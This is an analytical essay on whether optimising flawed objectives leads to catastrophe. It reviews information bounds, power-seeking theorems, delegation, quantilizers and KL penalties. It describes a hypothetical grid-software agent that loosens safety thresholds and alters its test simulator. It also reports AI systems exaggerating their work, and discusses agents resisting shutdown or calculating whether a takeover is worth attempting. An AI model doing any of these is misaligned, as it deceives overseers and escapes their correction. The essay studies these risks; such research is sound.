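In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that random outcomes are very bad and ask how much an objective must contain to avoid very bad ones. In their model, outcomes have true values between −1 and 1. A designer first fixes an objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

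Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set somewhere between primordial value and contemporary value. Contemporary value is the best average result of a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of people's values. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, and life would go on as before. Primordial value is the best average result of an agent that understands its environment perfectly but maximises an objective containing no information about either that environment or people's values. A superintelligent robot like this might rearrange the world to maximise some random function of its camera images, and few such arrangements would be good for people. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases in which primordial value is near zero and contemporary value is much higher.

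Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. A company scores the agent on how few outages occur and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which risks a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, and Marklund and colleagues stress that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But as with the Outcome Pump, there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

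The remaining ingredient is attainability, the chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A complete record of next year's events on the grid is an outcome with tiny attainability, because the weather alone will almost certainly rule it out. Marklund and colleagues prove that if performance is to reach the threshold, then

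information in the objective ≥ D / attainability,

where the attainability is that of the most attainable outcome. The information is the number of bits about people's true values that the objective contains, and a designer who conveys those values in a message of fixed length must make it at least that long. D is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If t is the threshold and q is the primordial term,

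D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

The primordial value is an average, and the primordial term is that average plus half the standard deviation of the results being averaged. If a few outcomes are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, a primordial term of 0.001 means that about four outcomes in a million are good.

A simple case shows why attainability has such a large effect. Suppose all outcomes are either good or bad, and each is attainable one time in a million. This is like dealing the outcomes at random into a million piles, of which the agent will be able to reach just one. The designer doesn't know which, so the objective has to rank a good outcome highest in a large share of the piles. An uninformed objective would do so in a share q of them. Raising that share to t takes at least D bits per pile. Because the values in different piles are independent, information about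 one pile doesn't help with any other, so the total is at least a million times D bits.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the primordial term is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits,

and the objective must contain about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A novel in plain text takes up about as much space. If the designer gets the information by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer, each answer supplies at most one bit, so at least 4 million answers are necessary. That is a lot of questions, but very little data by the standards of machine learning. The bound is only a minimum, though, and an objective with that much information could still be unsafe.

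Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger estimate for their coding agent. A single outcome is a full history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Since any one history is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer needs a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of them. That plan would take at least millions of terabytes to specify, more than anyone could supply. Varying the formula's other inputs while keeping the threshold at 0.5 shows which values give a result near that figure.

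| Primordial term | Attainability | D, in bits | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one in a million | 4 | 0.5 megabytes |
| one in a billion | one in a million | 14 | 1.7 megabytes |
| 0.001 | one in a billion | 4 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion | one in a million | 4 trillion | 500,000 terabytes |

Making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies the bound by a thousand. Making good outcomes rarer has much less effect, because D grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. With attainability at one in a million, the bound reaches hundreds of thousands of terabytes only if good outcomes are extremely rare. With the primordial term at 0.001, it reaches that size if even the most attainable outcome has a chance of only one in 10¹⁸.

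The terabytes in the coding example measure the length of a full description of one outcome, but D depends on how hard it is to pick out a good outcome. If one history in a thousand were good, about ten bits would be enough to identify a good one, however long its logs were. Sensible histories may be as rare as the terabyte figure implies, since almost every conceivable terabyte of log entries is gibberish, but a designer can exclude gibberish with one short rule. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. An agent that learns one blackout is bad would therefore learn nothing about a blackout a minute later.

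Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula then uses the attainability of whole groups. They argue that grouping changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. If every outcome in a group is attainable in the same environments, and those environments have no randomness, the group is no more attainable than any one of its members.

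At the opposite extreme, suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%. If every group is like this, the bound falls from 4 million bits to about six. Real cases presumably lie in between. A storm rules out many similar histories together, but a competent operator can usually find some way to keep the lights on. The size of the bound therefore depends heavily on how values and opportunities are spread across outcomes, and nobody has measured that spread for a real task.

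If the theorem's assumptions hold, catastrophe is the expected result for a fully capable agent whose objective contains too little information. The theorem doesn't rule out safe search, and Marklund and colleagues prove in the same paper that a suitably limited search can do better than no search. The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the agent maximises it. But companies often stop training early and then deploy a model whose weights no longer change. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly maximising an objective, and they leave open when it would behave as though it were.

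### When every plan's score is nearly right

Suppose instead that every plan's score is within some small amount ε of its true value. Let A be the plan with the highest true value and B the plan with the highest score. B's true value is at least its score minus ε. B's score is at least as high as A's, which is at least A's true value minus ε. So B's true value is at most 2ε below A's, however many plans there are and however strong the search is. For example, if a family scores a billion itineraries, each to within half a point out of ten, the one with the highest score is at most one point worse than the best.

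This is a special case of a theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) that holds for any set of options and any proxy. The loss from choosing the highest-scoring option is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is small if at least one good option has a score that is not much too low. The second is the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any option. Underrating most of the good plans therefore does little harm as long as the score is about right for one of them, but overrating a single terrible plan can ruin the choice. The bound is tight, meaning that the loss sometimes equals it.

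The 2ε bound refutes the claim that a strong search with a wrong objective always ends in catastrophe, because an objective can be slightly wrong about every plan and still lead the search to a plan close to the best available. The bound is consistent with the theorems about disaster because those involve large errors. The railway agent misjudged only one setting, but by the entire width of the scale, and a proxy that omits an attribute becomes more and more wrong as that attribute falls.

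The error must be small over a whole plan, and a small error at each step does not ensure this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can stay at a useful intermediate point or move on to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward but commits the agent to a very long time without any more. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the intermediate point, where it is a twentieth of the reward for the goal instead of zero. If the goal gives 1,000 and 100,000 unrewarded steps follow it, the average reward for going there is about 0.01 per step. Staying at the intermediate point gives a proxy reward of 50 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy never goes to the goal. Over 100,000 steps, the proxy reward for staying is 5 million too high.

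Testing a sample of plans cannot establish a uniform bound for a realistic objective. Suppose the designers check a million randomly chosen plans and find no serious error. They can be 95% confident that the score is badly wrong for fewer than about three plans in a million. A search over ten billion plans of the same kind could still come across 30,000 with badly wrong scores, and the test puts no limit on how large those errors are. If the search also considers unfamiliar kinds of plan, the test gives no evidence about how accurate their scores are.

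Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks are often close to the worst case. They studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded experience. Most tasks have a huge number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and the records contain too little information to judge most policies. The agent will therefore greatly overrate some policies, and since most policies are bad, the one it picks probably will be too. Researchers have often seen overestimation together with poor performance on standard benchmarks for this kind of learning.

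Maier and colleagues describe a similar pattern in trained models. These models behave nearly as intended on inputs like their training data, but far more functions fit any finite set of data than match the intention everywhere. They expect harmful over-optimisation by default because the remaining errors would stay harmless under strong optimisation pressure only if they met narrow conditions. This inference is weaker than the observation behind it because it assumes that the pressure will keep increasing until the errors dominate, and that nobody will find the conditions that keep them harmless.

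The measures that companies use today fit this picture of uneven errors. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) lists user ratings as a stand-in for helpfulness, benchmark scores for competence and passed tests for working code, and reports that AI systems learn to exploit the differences between these measures and what they stand for. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current systems exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems and say they have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. The errors are largest where work is hardest to check, so a small, uniform error doesn't describe real objectives well. But the failures Redwood describes are sloppy work presented as good work, which is far from the worst possible outcome.

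Real objectives seem to be nearly right about familiar plans and wrong by unknown amounts about the rest. The uniform bound still applies within any set of plans whose scores are off by at most ε, so a search that stays inside such a set loses at most 2ε compared with the best plan in it, but misses any better plan outside. For a search that goes further, the proofs do not establish whether the score overrates any catastrophic plans. Random errors would seldom favour catastrophe if catastrophic plans were rare, but errors could favour it systematically if seizing power raised the score under most objectives.

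## Whether most goals lead a planner to seek power

A system with a worthless goal, such as computing digits of pi, does little harm if it pursues that goal on its own machine. It threatens everyone only if its best plan involves taking the machines, energy and land that people depend on. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that the best plan usually would, because some steps help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. A system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off, so nearly every goal gives it a reason to stay running. Resources, better technology and sharper thinking also help with most goals. An agent also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, since it would then stop working towards the current one. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any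 final goal. If both ideas are right, someone who knows nothing about a very capable agent's goal can still predict that it will resist shutdown and gather resources. The assumption in the argument about random plans, that most successful plans take power, relies on instrumental convergence too.

### Counting end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this into a theorem, which a small decision tree can illustrate. An agent can go left, which switches it off for good, or right, where it chooses one of three rooms and stays there. Its goal assigns a reward to each of the four end states, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, and it cares only about which one it reaches. Those rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, and in each case the agent goes to the end state worth 10.

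| First move | End states | Assignments that make it best | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | switched off | 6 of 24 | 0.50 |
| Right | room 1, 2 or 3 | 18 of 24 | 0.75 |

Any four different rewards give the same count. The last column uses the paper's definition of power, which is roughly how well an agent in that position could do on average across many goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a single end state is worth 0.50 on average and the best of three is worth 0.75.

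The general theorem requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that, after swapping some labels, the agent could do on the right everything it could do on the left. If a goal makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. Every goal that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so at least as many goals favour right as favour left. "Most goals" means at least half of the relabelled versions of any given goal. The theorem doesn't support the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, since the agent would choose the off switch under a quarter of the goals in the tree.

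Researchers often model shutdown as a single state with no way out, so the result covers many situations in which somebody could switch an agent off. The result also implies that an agent will usually avoid smashing a vase, which would leave it fewer options, so keeping options open is not always bad for people.

The theorem assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can see all of it, and that the agent acts optimally. The version about end states also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking in their sense disempowers others.

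In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of perfect play and ask instead whether changing an agent's settings can redirect it. In their example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost on one side or reach a cherry or an apple on the other. Suppose his settings give the ghost a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so he picks the ghost. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes him pick the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes him pick the apple. Each setting that leads to the ghost therefore has two swapped versions that lead to fruit, so at least twice as many settings lead to fruit. The same reasoning works for much cruder ways of deciding, but it fails for an agent that picks the ghost whatever its settings are.

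The setting can also be the reward function that a company uses in training, so the argument also applies to trained agents that perform far from perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be easier to redirect, since a generally useful system must be able to take on many tasks. Their result covers many more kinds of agent, but it still gives every relabelled setting equal weight.

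### What an agent with random goals would choose

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to earn it, because it would take time and they might fail. An agent whose only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

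In a one-off choice between two acts, Gallow proves that random desires are as likely to favour either one. With more options or several stages, three biases appear. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The second bias is easy to see in a small case. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it just one. If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping wins two times in three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

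None of these biases is the same as a drive for survival or power. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. An agent with random desires tends to favour roulette, because it leads to more possible futures. A choice can also be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

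Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He defines power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept some risk to reach it. Staying alive roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, so it keeps every option it would have if it died.

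Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the prediction can fail. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Predicting which position more agents would choose therefore requires knowing something about their goals.

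### From possible goals to trained ones

Nobody chooses an AI system's goal by randomly rearranging rewards. Thorstad (2026) argues this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. This doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a random choice among the rearrangements.

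Suppose, for illustration, that 99 times in 100 training gives the agent in the tree a goal that accepts shutdown, and otherwise it assigns the four rewards at random. The agent then avoids shutdown 0.75% of the time. With a million rooms on the right instead of three, the figure rises only to about 1%. Adding rooms makes the agent more likely to avoid shutdown when training fails, but it doesn't make training fail more often. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that this may be hard.

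The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the left branch of the tree led to ten dreams instead of one off state, 10 of the 13 end states would be on the left, and the agent would choose to dream under most goals. A sensible agent would probably see all the dreams as much the same, but this reply appeals to what the agent cares about, which the counting argument was supposed to do without. The agent might also not care about the differences between the three rooms.

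Thorstad's case that trained goals should turn out well is less convincing. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs as fast as possible. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But as Yudkowsky said in his note on the Outcome Pump, a system can correctly predict that people will hate an outcome and still choose it. Current models, for example, can explain why honesty matters but still exaggerate their own work.

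Another argument for convergence doesn't assume random goals. Companies train agents to finish tasks, and an agent can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. If its goal rewards only finishing, it has a reason to avoid shutdown until it is done, even if its designers chose the task carefully. Incidents with deployed agents are better evidence than any count of how often training produces such a goal. But an agent that avoids shutdown for five minutes to finish making coffee is very different from one that tries to take over the planet.

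### From some power to all of it

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help with many of his own goals, and he pursues some of it, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and the theorems about end states don't establish it, since an agent could maximise its options in the theorems' sense in order to save the whales.

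An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes it in detail. The agent divides resources among regions of the universe and adds up how much it values the state of each. If it is indifferent to a region, it takes the resources there whenever they would do more for its goal elsewhere. If the region's state can change the total by at most *c*, it still takes them whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*. Thorstad replies that this is unsurprising, and that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight, so that resources would flow towards people. That answers the theorem if designers can do it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, which drove everything its proxy omitted to the minimum, shows what happens if they leave something out. Here the harm comes from indifference to what people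 need, so counting how many possible goals lead to power-seeking adds little to the argument.

Whether an agent would try to seize control also depends on its chance of success and on how well it could do otherwise. Tarsney points out that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and that nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent and a failed one is worth 0. An agent that can expect 0.9 without a takeover should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it can expect only 0.1, a chance of 11% is enough. An attempt would usually be a bad bet in a world of many strong rivals, but a good one for an agent so capable that it would almost certainly succeed, unless the agent were already nearly satisfied or disliked something about taking over.

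Gallow warns against assuming that more intelligent agents give up less to gain power, because what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants. This objection is fair for things the agent minds losing, but the probability of success doesn't depend on what the agent wants, and greater ability does raise it. The argument that catastrophe is the default is therefore strongest for agents that would be almost certain to succeed in taking power and whose goals give people little weight. Tarsney leaves open whether real agents will have such goals, and how far one agent's power comes at another's expense. If each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza the others suggested, they would all have absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, some of the power one gains must come from the others.

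### Delegating to an agent with different values

People often hand decisions to others who don't share their values. An investor hires an adviser who charges more than the investor would like, and a patient relies on a doctor who spends less time on the case than the patient would like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) work out when this is rational. They consider how closely the agent's values match those of the person delegating, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", meaning the options and problems open to it.

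A person would be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the two agreed almost perfectly. If the person learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent would have to share every preference between acts that the person then had. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less agreement. The person only has to expect better results, on average, when the agent handles the problems it would face than when the person handles alone the problems they would face.

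In one of the paper's examples, a box holds a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, all equally likely. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob can find out one amount that isn't in the box, but he judges money by its square root, so a loss of $400 counts as 20 and a gain of $225 as 15. He opens the box unless he has ruled out the $225. Work through the cases and this earns Alice about $10 on average, although his attitude to risk differs from hers. (Bob charges her $50 in the paper, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude from a score of right and wrong decisions that she should still hire him. In plain dollars that fee is far too high, but she would come out ahead if he charged $5.)

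The range of options an agent has can matter even more than its values. Herrmann and colleagues note that Alice should delegate even to someone who tries to minimise her winnings, if his worst option is better for her than her own best option. They also warn that a wider range of options can make things much worse if it includes much worse ones.

The rule still holds when the agent is far more capable than the person delegating, but it becomes very hard to apply. Bob could only open the box or leave it shut, so the most he could cost Alice was $400 and his fee. A far more capable agent might have options she has never thought of, and Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as one. If its values differ from hers, more accurate beliefs also make it better at getting what it wants at her expense. Suppose each delegated decision gains her one unit, except when the agent causes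 a loss of a million. Delegating is worthwhile only if such losses occur less than about once in a million decisions, and she would have to estimate their frequency for an agent whose plans she can't foresee. An investor faces less of this problem because an adviser can lose only so much money, and the investor can sue or switch advisers. The case for delegating to a much more capable agent with different values is therefore good only if people can limit its options to ones whose worst results they could accept.

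## Designs that limit how hard the search pushes

The disasters in the theorems happen only under strong optimisation. Cross and colleagues model optimisation as having an adjustable strength. At zero, the agent leaves the starting distribution over states of the world unchanged. As the strength increases, probability shifts towards the states that the agent scores highly. An objective that wrongly gives the worst state the highest score does no damage at zero and the greatest possible damage in the limit. Several designs try to keep optimisation at an intermediate strength, where the search beats ordinary human plans but rarely picks a terrible one. This works only if most of the gain comes at lower strengths than most of the harm.

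### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the best known of these designs, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that people would ordinarily carry out, weighted by how likely a person is to choose each one. It keeps the highest-scoring plans that together make up a fraction q of that distribution, then picks one at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution. When q is 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, it becomes a search for the highest-scoring plan that a person might choose. Unless q is very small, a program can approximate the method by sampling. For a q of one in a hundred, it could draw 10,000 plans from the base distribution and pick one at random from the best 100.

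Suppose the base distribution gives some plan a probability p. The quantilizer gives it a probability of zero if it ranks too low, and p/q if it makes the cut (or somewhat less if it sits right at the cut-off). No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Multiplying each plan's probability by the harm it would do, and adding up, gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

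MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most ten, and choosing from the top 1% by at most a hundred. The designers don't need to know what their score leaves out, because the bound holds for every possible kind of harm. But they need a base distribution that is already fairly safe.

If one base plan in a million is catastrophic and q is one in a thousand, a quantilizer's risk of catastrophe is at most one in a thousand per run. Over a thousand runs these limits add up to 1, so they no longer guarantee any safety. Even if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63%. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to a few important decisions than to a service that answers millions of requests a day.

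Taking the best of n random plans has a similar limit. A plan can win only if it is drawn, so it is at most n times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. However, no method with the same limit on harm as the quantilizer achieves a higher expected score. If a method made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as in a single draw, a harm that came from that plan alone would break the limit. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this constraint by giving the best plan as much probability as it allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

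Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true value as the score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k across the base distribution, then

expected true value ≥ average score of the plans kept − k/q.

The table shows what the formula guarantees when k is 0.01 and scores follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one.

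| q | Average score of plans kept | Largest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best when q is about one in forty. As q shrinks below that, the score rises slowly while the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/q. To find the best q, a designer would have to know k, the average harm people do that the score doesn't measure.

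The formula also assumes that the hidden part is never positive, but ordinary plans can have large unforeseen benefits. Suppose half of them do 1,000 units of unforeseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of unforeseen harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q at one half picks only harmful plans, and the average falls to −1,000. Taylor recognised this problem. Carey proves that if the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If it can be very good but only moderately bad, either imitation or outright maximisation offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

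Carey also tried the method in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards, so a system that maximised the score leaned and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people playing, did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, one quantilizer did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only in a pinball game, one of the two tasks where quantilizers did worse than imitation. A learned quantilizer only approximates the one in the theorem, and the approximation error can cancel the gain.

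### Where the base distribution comes from

The obvious source for a base distribution is a model trained to imitate people. But a very accurate model might predict a person's next action almost with certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost no alternatives to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes, and nobody would know how often those are catastrophic.

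The fraction q does little to make a quantilizer safe unless the base distribution is suitable. A quantilizer that keeps the top quarter of plans selects about as strongly as someone who picks the best of four attempts, which is 2 bits of selection. If a person makes the four attempts, that much selection can't do much damage. But if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, with shorter ones more likely, a quantilizer with a tiny q is roughly a perfect maximiser limited to short programs, and a short program can be dangerous.

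The hardest problem arises when ordinary plans almost never achieve the task. Suppose a fraction s of the base plans succeed and a fraction c are catastrophic. To get a plan that succeeds, the designer has to set q at about s, so the bound on the risk is c/s. If one plan in a thousand succeeds and one in a billion is catastrophic, the risk is at most one in a million. But if one plan in a trillion succeeds and one in a million is catastrophic, the bound is a million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed one. The actual risk in that case is the share of successful plans that are catastrophic, assuming the score puts all the successful plans at the top. Bensinger and Wentworth expect that share to be high for the most ambitious tasks, and a quantilizer does not lower it.

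One way around this is to split the task into steps that people sometimes manage and quantilize each step separately. If the harms from the steps simply add up, the expected total is still at most 1/q times what it would be if people did the steps. But some harms depend on a combination of steps. Taylor gives the example of two games in which the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount. Picking from the top eighth in each game separately makes both numbers at least 0.875, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. Any harm that occurs only when both numbers are that high therefore becomes 64 times as likely. Picking from the top eighth of all pairs would make it at most eight times as likely.

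The factor grows exponentially with the number of steps. In another of Taylor's examples, an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share. A computer somewhere records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the sequence as a program. People make each of these decisions half the time, but a million of them are enough to encode a hostile AI. Taylor thinks quantilizing steps independently is usually not dangerous, but the example shows that ordinary steps alone don't ensure a safe result.

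Another option is to add stranger plans to the base distribution. Carey's theorems give no protection for a plan that the base distribution never produces. Adding the plan gives it a probability, so the theorems' arithmetic applies again, but people can't use their experience of how often ordinary plans go wrong to judge it.

The quantilizer still counts against the claim that safe search is impossible. For a task at which people sometimes succeed and very rarely cause a catastrophe, it would find good plans far more reliably than they do, at a known and limited risk. However, the reference entry *Quantilization* calls it more a tool for thinking about the problem than a practical design. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), most methods that limit optimisation, including this one, had not been tested in the most advanced AI systems.

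### Penalising distance from the base distribution

The limit that AI companies do use is a penalty on KL divergence. If p(a) is the base probability of a plan and P(a) is its probability after the search, then

KL divergence = sum over plans of P(a) × log₂(P(a)/p(a)).

For a quantilizer, this is log₂(1/q), because every plan it can choose is 1/q times as likely as before. A q of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

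In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, one model learns from people's judgements to score answers. Training then rewards the chatbot for high-scoring answers and penalises it for diverging from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep its answers close to the kind of text on which the scores are reasonably accurate.

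A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's because it restricts how much more likely plans become on average, while a quantilizer restricts the increase for every plan. Suppose again that one base plan in a million is catastrophic. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 10 bits from the base distribution chooses a catastrophic plan at most about 0.1% of the time. Another search with the same divergence could choose catastrophic plans 55% of the time and behave normally otherwise. It would do this only if the score strongly favoured those plans, but the limit is meant to protect against that case.

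Marklund and colleagues, who proved how much information a safe objective needs, also study what happens when an objective contains too little. Their search chooses the distribution over plans that maximises λ × expected score − KL divergence from the base distribution, where λ is the optimisation pressure. If the KL divergence uses natural logarithms, the solution multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. In an invented example, nearly half the base plans have a score and true value of 0, nearly half have a score and true value of 1, and one in a million has a score of 10 and a true value of −1,000.

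| λ | Chance of the terrible plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 17 in a million | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 112 in a million | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.2% | −11 |
| 2 | 99% | −991 |

A little pressure helps because good plans usually score higher than useless ones. But as the pressure increases, the terrible plan's probability grows much faster and soon outweighs the gain. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base distribution consists of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's values. They assume a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that these uninformed policies differ in how well they would turn out. Then for any amount of information about people's values, however small, there is an objective that uses no more than that amount and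 a positive λ for which the average result is better than that of the best uninformed policy.

The theorem shows that a useful setting exists but gives no method for finding it. It also doesn't cover every objective, because it lets the objective be chosen along with λ. If bad plans tend to score higher than good ones in the base distribution, even the weakest optimization pressure does harm. The improvement might also be tiny, and because it is only an average, there can still be a small chance of something terrible. In the example, the best row of the table has 17 times the original risk of disaster. So the theorem shows that a flawed objective can be useful, but not that safe search is possible.

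Marklund and colleagues consider stopping training early a similar limit, because both restrict how much the agent learns about its environment. They also point out that such limits reduce how much good a system can do, and they regard lowering the risk without limiting the benefit as an open problem.

### When scoring errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the KL divergence small can fail completely as a precaution when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If scores under the original model have a heavy upper tail, then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

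Suppose, for example, that an answer's score exceeds t with probability 1/t². The original model then produces an answer with a score above a million once in a trillion times. Suppose a new policy produces such an answer once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves exactly like the original model. Its average score rises by at least 100, yet its KL divergence is less than 0.003 bits. If it instead produces a score above a billion once in ten million times, the average still rises by at least 100, and the KL divergence falls below four millionths of a bit. The larger the error the policy exploits, the less often it has to exploit it for the same average gain. This doesn't work if scores follow a bell curve, because very high scores are then so improbable that making them even slightly common requires a large KL divergence.

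The policy gives the same answers as the original model 9,999 times in 10,000, so people get almost no benefit from the enormous score. "Catastrophic" in the title means that optimisation achieves nothing of value, not that it causes a disaster. If true value has light tails in both directions, a small KL divergence can't make its average much worse either. The danger is greater if the rare answers that differ from the original model's can do harm as extreme as their scores.

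Quantilizers can also select for errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues also consider choosing at random among all answers that score above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, then raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value of the chosen answers to the original model's average. The highest scores come almost entirely from error, so a smaller q adds risk without benefit. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, stronger selection can raise the average true value without limit.

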